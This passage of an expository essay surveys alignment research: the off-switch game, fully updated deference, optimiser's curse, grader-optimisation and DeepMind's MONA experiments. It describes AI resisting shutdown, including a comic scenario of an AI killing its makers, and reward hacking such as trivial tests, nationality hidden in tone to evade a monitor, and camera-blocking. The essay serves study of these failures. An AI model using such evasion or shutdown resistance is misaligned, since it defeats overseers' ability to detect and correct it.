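Here $\dot\pi$ is how quickly the human's chance of allowing the plan rises as the plan gets better, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well her decisions track the plan's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

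Later work kept this trade-off but changed the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell curve and the specific pattern of human error as unrealistic. It proves that, for any beliefs and any kind of human irrationality, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes the same weakness, that a robot has less reason to defer when it is too certain of what the human wants and knows she is irrational.

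Designers can't solve this by making the robot extremely unsure of what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. A robot with no idea what the human wants can't pick a sensible plan to propose.

### When living people disagree with the idealised judge

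The off-switch result assumes that the person at the switch knows the value the robot aims at. She may not know it if that value is an idealised judge's verdict. Suppose the idealised judge would rate a plan at +10 and the robot knows this, but living people would stop the plan. If the robot defers to them, it gets 0 instead of 10.

The robot treats these people like the toddler in the car, even if they are thoughtful adults. The more time and knowledge the designer gives the idealised judge, the more often a living person's decision will differ from the judge's. Making the judge wiser may therefore give the robot less reason to obey any living person.

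Yudkowsky discussed a version of this conflict in 2004. He thought that if Fred has heard another person's argument and still disagrees, that should settle it, because people are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. But he didn't think it would help Fred to have a powerful AI that, like a genie, explains why a wish is dangerous and then grants it anyway when he insists.

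The idealised judge might object to the robot overriding people. Suppose it would rate the plan at +10 with everyone's consent but subtract 15 if the robot carried it out over their protests. Overriding them would then score −5, so the robot stops when told. Yudkowsky's escape hatch relied on something like this. If people's extrapolated wishes were that nobody should carry out their extrapolated wishes, the AI would replace itself with something else they wanted, or shut down in an orderly way.

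In either case, living people are protected only as far as the idealised judge wants them to be, and only if the agent estimates that correctly. Yudkowsky's paper also contains a more cautious rule, that our distant, wiser selves should find it easy to veto something but hard to order something done that we can't understand. Under that rule, a +10 from a judge nobody alive can understand would not be enough to proceed. Yudkowsky demoted the rule in the same paper because he feared it would make a bad first version of the system too hard to replace.

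His later account on Arbital adds a check by one living volunteer, who looks at what the AI has worked out and answers only "proceed" or "stop". To keep the project's programmers from learning anything else and steering the result, the volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop".

Such a check blocks improvements as well as disasters. In an Arbital thought experiment, ancient Greeks build this AI, look at the future it has planned for them, and recoil because nobody in it dies gloriously in battle. But if they refuse to look and have made a mistake in the program, the AI might turn their world into paperclips. An agent that cares only about the idealised judge's verdict also has a reason to evade the volunteer if it expects the volunteer to say "stop". The check therefore has to be part of the agent's aim or something the agent cannot evade.

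### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky argues that uncertainty doesn't give a robot a lasting reason to accept shutdown, even while it still has much to learn from people. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The robot can avoid being switched off, learn what it needs from people, and then act on what it has learned, an option that the simplest version of the off-switch game leaves out.

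In the earlier example, the plan is worth +10 or −6. Suppose that if it is bad, a different plan would score 10, and that if people switch the robot off, they will achieve 4 by themselves. Deferring is then worth $0.5\times10+0.5\times4=7$. If the robot stays on until it knows which plan is right, it gets 10. The difference of 3 is a reason to resist shutdown now, before it has learned anything, and this difference grows as the robot becomes more capable relative to the people who would take over.

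*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as a short comic scene. An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its makers try to switch it off, arguing that it may get the colour wrong if it proceeds now, whereas they would surely fill the universe with things in colours they like. The AI asks what their favourite colour is. They tell it red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips.

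In their own paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged the gap. In their model, the robot can learn about the objective only from the human's decision about the switch. They note that if the robot had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act.

One could try to close the gap by making the robot believe that it can't learn the right goal by watching people. Yudkowsky answers that this belief would also remove the robot's reason to defer to them. It defers only if it thinks people tend to act in ways that serve the right goal, and if they do, it can learn about that goal by watching them.

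Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, replied that continuing to observe is also an action. The robot can announce that it plans to keep observing and give people the chance to say no, and their answer is useful unless observing is certain to be harmless. In the example, if people agree to be watched, the robot reaches 10 without resisting anyone. The conflict arises when they would switch it off first. Russell's reply covers that case if their refusal is good evidence that observing is a mistake by the robot's own standard. If that standard is an idealised verdict, a refusal may be better evidence that people are frightened than that observing is a mistake.

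Russell also objected that the AI Yudkowsky describes is certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero at the start. If they had excluded the true goal but allowed one that gave people 99.9% of the value, he thought the result would probably still be far better than anything people could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky replied that the AI doesn't have to be certain. It stops investigating when learning more is no longer worth the resources it would take, and then acts on the average of the goals it still thinks possible. He expects acting on that average to be disastrous under any rule for learning human values that anyone now knows how to state.

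According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, the two men disagree mainly about whether the AI could end up with a wrong picture of human values that nobody can correct. If it could, Yudkowsky's argument holds. For an agent that aims at an idealised verdict, the part that could be wrong is the definition of the judge. An agent with a good definition may be doing what people would want on reflection when it resists shutdown. But if the definition is bad, the agent may learn exactly what that judge would say, and it will then have no reason to let anyone change the definition.

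### Whether "considered at length" can be specified

Anyone can write down a procedure and call its output a considered verdict. Yudkowsky jokes about a program that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and reads his wishes from how its leaves wave. Fred would object to that, but a designer could make subtler mistakes that Fred wouldn't notice. Even an ordinary phrase like "know more" depends on judgments about what matters, since someone has to decide what to teach Fred first and which of his changes of mind count as learning.

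Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer her all three at once, find out which she enjoys most, or explain that her preferences are circular and ask again. These methods could lead to three different toppings, and "what she would want after thinking about it" doesn't specify which method to use.

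Yudkowsky names three ways extrapolating a person's wishes can go badly. Spread is how unpredictable or random the result is, muddle is how much the person's wishes contradict each other, and distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now.

Spread can remove the reason to investigate. Suppose the sleeping user would choose A if she first heard the case for the job and B if she first heard the case against it, and the definition doesn't fix the order. Then no diary or brain scan can raise the assistant's expected score above 5. But the assistant might use a lot of resources before it discovers this. Yudkowsky would have a young AI stop guessing when an extrapolation becomes too chaotic, leave the problem pending, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. If the designer fixes the order in advance, the verdict becomes definite and the assistant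 again has a reason to learn it, but the verdict may depend more on the designer's choice than on the user's values.

Christiano worried that very long reflection could produce strange answers even if the definition is precise. Someone who thinks for a very long time inside a thought experiment may come to care less about the real world, or become convinced she is living in a simulation. For approval-directed agents, he preferred a more ordinary standard, such as what a person would say after a few hours at her desk under normal conditions.

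One defence of approval-direction is that nobody has to define reflection. An AI could learn from examples of approval given after reflection, as other systems learn from labelled data, and errors in what it learned might only make it less useful. This is plausible for a few hours of reflection, because people can think for that long and record their answers. But nobody can supply an example of what a person would say after a thousand years of reflection, so the AI would have to extrapolate far beyond its examples.

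A shorter deliberation also makes the idealised judge more like the real user. The assistant can sometimes let her think for a few hours and then ask her, which takes fewer resources than modelling her brain, and she can correct it if it has guessed wrong. But a few hours may still not be enough for the judge to tell the trellis from the stream.

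## Mistakes in the agent's own picture of the judge

However long the imagined judge deliberates, the agent never hears the verdict. It chooses by its own estimate, which it may have built from past ratings, from what people have written or from a description of the judge. For an act $a$, let $J(a)$ be the verdict the judge would give and $\hat J(a)$ the agent's estimate of that verdict, so that

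$$\hat J(a)=J(a)+e(a),$$

where $e(a)$ is the agent's error. If the assistant misjudges how its sleeping user feels about early trains, it may book one she would have refused. Demski's change, which makes the agent judge plans by the user as she is now, doesn't help here, because the assistant is wrong about the present user.

These errors matter more when the agent compares many acts and takes the one with the highest estimate. An act can rank first because the judge would strongly approve of it or because the agent overestimates that approval, and usually both contribute. This is known as the optimiser's curse.

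### How much of the winning score is error

Suppose that true approval and the error in estimating it vary independently from act to act, each along a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate is their sum, so it has variance 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 3.24, so the highest estimated rating among 1,000 acts averages $1.41\times3.24\approx4.6$. Approval and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average each accounts for half of that act's estimated rating, or about 2.3.

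| Acts compared | Winner's estimated rating | Winner's true approval | True approval of the best act on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

On these assumptions the curse is fairly mild. The agent expects too much and misses the best act, but it still does better the more acts it compares. If it knows the two variances, it can halve every estimate, which makes its expectations correct on average without changing its choice.

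The assumptions leave out several things that could make the errors worse. One is that an agent probably understands some acts better than others. Suppose a familiar act has an estimated rating of 3 with an error variance of 0.25, and a strange act has an estimated rating of 6 with an error variance of 4. To discount these estimates correctly, Arthur should divide each by 1 plus its error variance, which gives $3/1.25=2.4$ for the familiar act and $6/5=1.2$ for the strange one. He is supposed to maximise the expected rating, which already includes this discount if he calculates it correctly. But if he wrongly thinks he understands the strange act as well as the familiar one, he calculates $6/1.25=4.8$ for it and chooses it.

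The bell curve also makes huge errors extremely rare, but a learned model may make them more often. Suppose one act in 1,000 triggers a flaw that adds 10 to the act's estimated approval. An agent that compares 10 acts has about a 1% chance of finding such an act, while an agent that compares 1,000 has a 63% chance. If exactly one of the 1,000 acts triggers the flaw, the agent will almost always choose it, even though the judge would on average like it no better than an act picked at random.

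### Turner's two children

Turner had earlier defended approval against Ngo's argument that it leads to power-seeking, but in 2022 he criticised it for a different reason. He objected to any design in which the agent's main aim is to make some evaluation come out high, and he calls this grader-optimisation. The grader doesn't have to exist. In one of his examples, plans are evaluated by how highly Albert Einstein would rate them if he thought about them for a while. Einstein is dead and can't be bribed, but an agent that wants only a high rating has a reason to look for plans that would fool him.

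Turner imagines a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or she can make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour. Turner calls the first version of the son value-child and the second evaluation-child. At first they act alike. But evaluation-child picks his plans by consulting a model of his mother, and as he gets cleverer he notices its quirks. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so the model scores plans slightly higher if they keep him near the gym. He starts studying a little less and spending more time there. Much later he works out that if he scrawls certain symbols on an unused blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model returns 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

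Evaluation-child hasn't manipulated his mother, who may never see the blackboard. Value-child can make mistakes too, such as overestimating how much work a plan involves. But in Turner's view, value-child gains nothing by looking for such mistakes, whereas evaluation-child gets exactly what he wants by finding them.

Turner was about 95% confident that people will not train a grader that is secure against an agent of the same intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He didn't think giving the judge more time would solve this. If a group of people spent 5,000 years evaluating each plan, some long sequence of actions could still impair them as they studied it and make them write down an enormous number. Christiano had acknowledged in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* that a system that learns from real people's ratings may similarly produce proposals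 that distort a person's judgment as soon as she looks at them. He noted that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker.

### Whether Arthur is like evaluation-child

Turner includes approval-directed agents among the designs he wants people to give up, but he qualifies this because Arthur searches over single acts, which are far fewer than plans. If Arthur has only a few options, they are unlikely to include one that exploits a quirk in his picture of Hugh. But if an act can be anything that fits into three paragraphs of English, Turner expects a clever Arthur to find and take acts that exploit such quirks.

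Shah wasn't convinced that grader-optimisers form a clear category. Turner had sketched a program for an agent that cares about diamonds. It proposes changes to its plan, predicts their consequences, and keeps the changes it expects to produce more diamonds. Shah asked why this agent doesn't count as a grader-optimiser if Arthur does, since both choose whatever some predictive model scores highest. The best distinction he could find was whether the grader would approve a plan that involves fooling it. An agent that wants a high reading from its diamond detector will readily fool the detector. But a grader that considers the whole plan, including the part where the agent fools it, may give the plan a low score. Shah thought approval-directed agents could be of either kind, depending on the details.

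Turner admitted that he was still somewhat confused about where to draw the line, but he answered that the two kinds of agent would think of different plans. An agent trained to get high scores from a grader learns a lot about that grader, so it will easily think of ideas such as studying how the grader works. An agent rewarded for diamonds during training will mostly have ideas about diamonds. Shah replied that the danger then depends on each agent's training history, which Turner's argument had largely left out.

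Shah also pointed out that giving an agent good values directly can go wrong. The mother who wants a value-child might end up with a boy who values challenging work and keeps signing up for harder courses while his grades fall. Developers who want diamonds might reward an AI for plans to make pretty, transparent rocks, and it might later fill the universe with clear quartz. Another participant countered that grader-optimisers share this problem, because training can produce the wrong grader, and have a second one, because the agent searches for the grader's errors. Shah thought the size of the problems mattered more than their number, and that a grader with errors can still be safe if the agent can't exploit them.

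Christiano had given a related answer in *Abstract approval-direction*. Building Arthur requires a definition of Hugh's approval and a system that reliably finds actions Hugh would strongly approve of. Building a goal-directed agent requires a definition of its goal and a system that finds ways to achieve it, and Christiano thought the difficulties were equally serious in both cases. This is a reasonable defence of approval-direction against goal-direction, its main alternative, but it doesn't make Arthur's picture of Hugh any more accurate.

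He also expected Arthur's mistakes to do less harm. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he suggests that an Arthur who plainly misunderstands Hugh will mostly be useless, and that Hugh can guard against deeper misunderstandings by approving of Arthur consulting him. When the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes want Arthur to ask even if Arthur already knows the answer, so that Arthur also asks when he wrongly thinks he knows it.

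But Arthur scores "consult Hugh" alongside the other acts on the list. If a flaw adds 10 to his estimate for some scheme, the scheme will probably score higher than consulting Hugh as well. The remedy works better as a rule that Arthur must consult Hugh before doing anything unusual, as long as his idea of what is unusual doesn't depend on the flawed estimate.

Christiano hoped that approval would also govern Arthur's internal steps. If it did, Arthur would have no reason to search for acts that Hugh rates highly by mistake, because Hugh wouldn't approve of the search.

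### The idol who condemns the trick

Byrnes found something like this in ordinary human psychology. In *act based approval directed agents for ida skeptics* (2026), he describes a man called Alex who takes pride in being honest. Byrnes thinks this pride goes back to at least one person, whom he calls Hugh, who values honesty and whom Alex greatly admires. When Alex thinks of himself as honest, he feels an immediate burst of pleasure, which Byrnes attributes to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward.

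Alex would love Hugh's praise, and he may be sure he could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. If the trick worked, the real Hugh would be impressed. But Alex has to decide now, and the Hugh he imagines is appalled by the plan as soon as Alex considers it. That makes the plan feel bad to Alex, so he drops it.

The idol may be dead or fictional, since all that matters is what Alex believes his idol would think. Byrnes says that people sometimes act on this kind of pride even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it. He sees this as evidence that a highly intelligent mind can work this way. He doesn't claim that people always act on this pride, because other motives can outweigh it.

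The imagined Hugh would disapprove if Alex carried out a trick he recognised as one, or deliberately looked for flaws in his picture of Hugh, so he can stop Alex from doing either. This removes the motive that worries Turner in evaluation-child. But the selection effect doesn't require a motive. If Alex's picture of Hugh has a quirk and Alex happens to think of a plan that triggers it, the imagined Hugh will approve of the plan. An AI system that considers a million plans is much more likely to come across one like this.

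Byrnes leaves two problems unsolved. The first is what happens when the AI's learned stand-in for the judge differs from the real judge. The AI needs a stand-in because no real person could inspect its plans as it thinks, since there would be billions or trillions of them in a form that people can't read. The second problem is what to do when the judge can't understand a plan, as in his example of futuristic nanotechnology. A commenter suggested rewarding the AI for explaining its ideas until a simulated person could repeat the experiments, and rejecting whatever it can't explain. This might help with plans that people could understand if taught, but it rules out any that they couldn't.

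Another commenter asked what would correct an imagined judge who is wrong. Someone who admires a living person may eventually find out what that person really thinks, but someone who admires a cartoon character will never get that kind of correction. The commenter saw no feedback that would bring the imagined approval back if it drifted away from what is good. Byrnes replied that he had no plan for building safe AI and was studying pride to learn how it works, much as the Wright brothers studied soaring birds. A third participant worried that an AI might imagine the approval of a group of AIs instead of people, and that its values would drift along with the group's.

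Real feedback is hard to use well with any agent that aims at hypothetical approval. Real ratings from Hugh could correct Arthur's picture of him, at least for verdicts Hugh can reach in a few hours. But the more often designers use real ratings to keep that picture accurate, the more they have to worry about Arthur influencing the ratings.

### When the mistakes favour power

An agent with a mistaken picture of its judge may do things that nobody would endorse, but many of these acts will have nothing to do with power. Evaluation-child's symbols on the blackboard, for example, gain him no money and no control over anyone. Whether the agent's errors lead it to seek power depends on which acts they favour.

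Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 acts in the earlier calculation would give the agent more control over people, and that the judge likes them as much as the others on average. If the agent's errors for these acts are like its errors for the rest, it ranks one of the ten highest 1% of the time. If it overrates all ten by 3, this happens nearly three quarters of the time. If it underrates them by 3, this almost never happens.

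Christiano thinks that even a fairly weak reasoner can learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of acts that take control away from him. The agent could get a simple rule like this right even if it made many mistakes about the details of what Hugh approves of.

He also raises a more worrying case, where a botched definition of Hugh describes some other intelligent judge with its own aims. This judge would approve of acts that look reasonable to the real Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would notice the mistake and fix it, ending the judge's influence. Arthur would then have a reason to deceive Hugh, even though he still aims to do what his judge approves of. Christiano thought a failed definition of Hugh was unlikely to describe someone else of similar intelligence by accident.

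### Means mistaken for ends

One systematic error could favour power more directly. People approve of many things only because of what those things lead to, and a system that learns from their approval may conclude that they want the things themselves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook more vegetables if she prefers the taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them only for her health.

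An agent that moves between three states illustrates how much damage a slight confusion can do. The first state gives no reward, and the agent usually takes a long time to leave it. The second gives a reward of $-1$ per step but leads to the third, which gives a large reward $M$ and then sends the agent back to the first. Suppose $M$ is 20 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the first state at each step. A full round takes $100+1+1=102$ steps on average and earns a total reward of $20-1=19$, or about 0.19 per step.

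Suppose the agent has learned the right reward for the first and third states, but has learned a reward of 1 instead of $-1$ for the second. Going round gives an average learned reward of $(1+20)/102\approx0.21$ per step, while staying in the second state gives 1, so the agent stays there for good. Its true reward is then $-1$ at every step, which is the worst possible result in this example.

Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion by writing the learned reward, up to a change of scale and a constant, as

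$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V,$$

where $r$ is what people value in a state for its own sake and $V$ is how good they expect things to be from that state onwards. The number $\beta$ is the degree of confusion, from just above 0 to 1. With the figures above, a $\beta$ of 0.07 is enough to trap the agent. They prove that any fixed degree of confusion will trap it, however slight, if $M$ is large enough and the chance of leaving the first state is small enough.

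They also explain how such a confusion can arise. A common way to learn a reward is to ask people which of two short stretches of behaviour they prefer, and to assume they choose the one with more reward. But people may also consider the situation each stretch leaves the agent in. If they do, and each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the method learns $V$ instead of $r$ once there are enough comparisons to link all the states.

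In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent with a learned reward to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key to finish the level, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The learned reward was high when the agent climbed the ladder, which suggests that the reward model scored a step towards the goal as if it were the goal.

A hypothetical case about shutdown is closer to the worry about power. Suppose people want an AI system to switch itself off. They will approve of steps toward shutdown, and if the system learns to value those steps for themselves, it may stay on to keep taking them. Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged to win more games, but this system avoids shutdown because it has misunderstood what people wanted.

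The proof covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble in other settings where the agent can't often return to the states people really value, but can easily return to unpleasant states that lead to them. They also think real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their definition of confusion exactly, and leave the question of how often the problem occurs in practice to later work.

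The trap also requires an agent that adds up its rewards over time, which Arthur doesn't do. If Hugh forecasts correctly, he rates moving on to the third state above staying in the second, so Arthur moves on.

But Arthur could confuse means with ends while learning what Hugh likes. Suppose Hugh approves whenever Arthur borrows a field, because each time there are berries to pick. Arthur might conclude that Hugh likes him to have fields, and keep collecting them even when there are no berries. Land, money and staying switched on are useful for many purposes, so Hugh will probably approve of them in many situations. They would then be among the means Arthur is most likely to mistake for ends.

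## Experiments on training by step-by-step approval

Nobody has built Arthur, but Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind have trained language models and simple grid-world agents in a similar way. Their method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). An overseer scores each action by how useful it seems for the rest of the task. Training then reinforces the action based on that score and any immediate reward, regardless of what happens later. They tested whether this keeps models from learning to cheat over several steps, even if the overseer can't detect the cheating.

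The experiments focused on cheating that takes at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, an agent might block a sensor, which earns it nothing, and later collect a reward that the sensor would have prevented. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces blocking the sensor because it credits the later reward to that earlier action.

### Which rewards reach which action

Suppose an episode has $T$ steps and the agent receives reward $r_i$ at step $i$. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the action at step $i$ according to

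$$r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\cdots+\gamma^{T-i}r_T,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. MONA reinforces the same action according to

$$r^I_i+r^A_i.$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. In practice, the researchers run the model through whole episodes, split them into single steps, and train on each step as if nothing followed it.

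Later events can therefore affect training on an action only through the overseer's forecast of them. The overseer may think for a long time or ask other people, but shouldn't base the score on the action's actual results.

The causal-path test gives different results for ordinary training and MONA. In ordinary training, an action can affect every later state and reward, and all the rewards count towards the agent's utility. Under MONA, only paths that end at the current step count, so the agent has no control incentive over later states or rewards. It still has a control incentive over its current approval, which it might raise by persuading a human rater that a bad action will turn out well.

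Developers often score each step of a model's work, which they call process supervision, but this isn't enough to give this protection. In his interview with Filan, Lindner says that some people once used the term for what MONA does, but that it now usually means rewarding each step and still training on the sum of the rewards. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses rewards of this kind, where the best action depends on the total reward still to come and not on the action's own score. Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same step rewards, so their comparison isolates the effect of letting later rewards count towards earlier actions.

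### Writing tests that are too easy

In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solves short programming problems. For each problem, it writes ten tests and then code that should pass them. A second language model rates the tests for correctness, and this rating serves as the approval. The score for the code depends mainly on how many of Gemini's own tests it passes, so Gemini can cheat by writing tests that are correct but trivial.

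Some invented scores show why the two methods reinforce different tests. The rating of the tests has a tenth of the weight of the code score, as in the experiment, and there is no discounting.

| First action | Score for the tests | Later score for the code | Ordinary training reinforces by | MONA reinforces by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write varied tests | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Write easy tests | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

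The real models behaved much like this. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When one problem asked for code to sort a list of numbers, the ordinary model tested only a list that was already sorted and wrote code that returned the list unchanged, while the MONA model wrote code that sorted it. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary models earned more reward in training, but the MONA models did better on good tests that the researchers had kept back.

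Filan wasn't sure how much of this to credit to MONA. If the rater had given easy and varied tests the same score, nothing in MONA would have pushed the model away from the easy ones. Lindner agreed, though he didn't think the model would have started out writing easy tests. He suspected that the rater gave thorough tests slightly higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. The result therefore supports the claim that if the overseer even mildly prefers honest work at the first step, a later reward can't reverse that preference.

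MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The model can write good tests and then write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Lindner says this sometimes happened under both methods, and the researchers discouraged it with a penalty for long code. They think such cheating is usually easier to notice than a plan spread over several steps.

### Hiding nationality in a loan summary

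The second environment gives the model a monitor to evade. The model summarises an invented loan application, then decides whether to accept the application after seeing only the summary. The monitor, another language model, provides the approval and penalises any mention or hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary.

The researchers built the data so that the correct decision is always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while income and expenses point to the correct decision only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A model that ignores nationality can therefore average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$, while one that uses it can average 1.

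The MONA models scored roughly 0.4, the score possible without using nationality, and the ordinary models scored higher. Both kinds almost entirely avoided the monitor's penalty, which averaged less than 0.002 out of a possible 1. To test whether the ordinary models were using nationality, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application and kept the same answer counted as correct. The ordinary models' scores fell sharply, and the MONA models' scores hardly changed.

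The ordinary models had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, a teacher earned \$61,468 a year and spent \$61,113. The summary emphasized her very low debt-to-income ratio when the application listed her as Welsh, but emphasized her very limited disposable income when it listed her as English. The monitor missed the signal even though it had access to the whole text.

The monitor had little effect on these results. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

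The approval didn't reward useful summaries either, so Filan asked why the MONA model kept writing them. Lindner answered that each application contained only five to ten relevant facts and the summaries had no length limit, so the model could repeat nearly everything. He expected worse decisions if the applications were long and the summaries had to be short, unless the overseer also rewarded relevance. This environment therefore provides good evidence about cutting off later rewards, but only weak evidence that an overseer's foresight can or can't guide a model through a hard task.

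### Blocking the camera

The third environment is a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. The researchers want it to push in one box, but it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then putting both boxes into the hole.

Here the researchers needed a separate source of approval because pushing a box into the hole brings only an immediate reward. They first trained an expert agent to put exactly one box in the hole, then approved each action according to how well the expert could expect to do afterwards. Blocking the camera earns no extra approval because the expert would never push in a second box.

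Heath lists figures from Farquhar and colleagues for agents controlled by neural networks. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did what the researchers wanted 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did what the researchers wanted 99.9% of the time.

To test whether MONA merely steers agents away from discovering the trick, the researchers started MONA training with an agent that always cheated. MONA stopped reinforcing the trick, and the agent unlearned it and learned to push in one box, in about as many steps as an agent learning from scratch.

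### How far ahead training can look

The researchers also varied how many future steps counted towards each action, from 1 to the full 50. With accurate approval, an agent that counted only one step behaved well. As the number grew, agents began to block the camera, first from starting positions where doing so brought a quick reward and then from all of them. In a version where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, more future steps had to count before agents began to cheat.

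When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents had to look further ahead to do the task well, which narrowed the range of horizons that were both safe and useful. Lindner recalls that a horizon of roughly 5 to 15 steps still worked with noisy approval. Agents with no approval also needed a longer horizon, but they cheated less than agents with very noisy approval.

Lindner was surprised by how little the noise hurt, but he calls random errors fairly benign because they are unlikely to favour every step of a subtle plan, whereas a consistent bias might. He expects people's biases not to favour preparations for cheating, though he regards this as an open question.

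A longer horizon doesn't always produce better results. For example, suppose one route gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on successive steps, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first route and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second route and ends with −91. An agent that looks three steps ahead takes the first route.

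The short-sighted agent does well here by luck, and an agent could also start cheating by luck if the steps that prepare for it happened to score well immediately. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't guarantee that MONA prevents multi-step cheating. Lindner says they found no assumptions they were happy with that would support such a guarantee.

### Approval that follows results

In a further loan experiment, the researchers kept MONA's short horizon but changed the source of approval. They gave each summary to a copy of the language model that received no further training, had the copy decide on the loan, and approved the summary based on whether that decision was correct. The MONA model soon learned to hint at nationality through tone, and the copy's decisions followed the hints.

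The model didn't have to coordinate with its own later step for this to happen. Each summary earned approval for the result it produced, so the immediate score again included the later payoff. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what it achieves in the world.

Even a pure forecast can favour cheating if it accurately predicts the wrong reward. In the camera environment, an overseer who gave credit for the second box would approve of blocking the camera, and a MONA agent looking only one step ahead would block it.

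MONA doesn't resolve Ngo's worry, since an overseer may also approve of steps that gain the agent money or wider access. Blocking a camera is a way of escaping oversight, but none of the three environments let an agent accumulate resources or resist shutdown, so the experiments don't measure how often a human overseer would approve of such steps.

### What the protection costs

In the programming task, the MONA models scored lower in training but wrote better code because the score was faulty. If a score is accurate, an agent that scores lower performs worse, for example because it misses a brilliant strategy whose value no overseer can see.

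An agent trained with MONA can still surpass its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for an action equals the reward an expert could expect to get afterwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert, whereas perfect imitation would only match the expert. Lindner also finds it much easier to recognise a good research proposal than to invent one, so he thinks feedback from people like him could train an AI to be a better researcher than they are. Filan suggested testing how far an AI can surpass its overseer by training a Go program on the judgments of a strong amateur, but Lindner didn't report any such experiment.

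Designers also have to choose how much work counts as one step. Lindner would let an agent work for perhaps an hour instead of a day, then judge whether its approach is good. He thinks a step should be as long as possible without giving the agent time to cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people can't undo. If useful work takes longer than that, designers must accept either weaker agents or more danger.

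Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can still notice most cheating and correct the reward. They intend it for later systems that might learn to hide behaviour that a monitor penalises. For example, an agent that makes money by sending malicious code might learn to compress the code so that a scanner misses it. Ordinary training would reinforce the compression because it leads to more money, but MONA would reinforce it only if the overseer saw a benefit in compressing the code.

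### Replications and realistic tasks

Heath, an independent researcher, published a reproduction and extension of the camera experiment in March 2026. He re-ran the simpler version, which uses a table of values instead of a neural network, and checked the neural-network figures against the released data. This confirms what the original runs found, but it doesn't independently repeat those runs.

Heath's extension replaced the expert's judgment with a learned one. One classifier estimated how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour, and another estimated how likely it was to be part of cheating. The approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what Heath wanted only 11.9% of the time.

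This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of his settings had only one run. He points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to cheat. Longer training might make the agent more competent or bring the cheating back.

The original team also tested an environment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including hiding their spending limits in their opening bids, but settled into bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers blame the training set-up and left the environment out of their main results. The result shows that ordinary training doesn't always produce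 the multi-step exploit that a designer expects.

Lindner most wants to see MONA tested on agents that people would really want to build. Such agents now work on longer tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of them, explains that feedback on separate steps has become a central problem because a single reward at the end provides less and less information about each step. But developers can give better feedback on steps without adopting MONA. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026), for instance, redistributes the credit for a final result among the actions that led to it, so the result still reinforces the preparations for a successful exploit.

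### Whether short steps keep aims short

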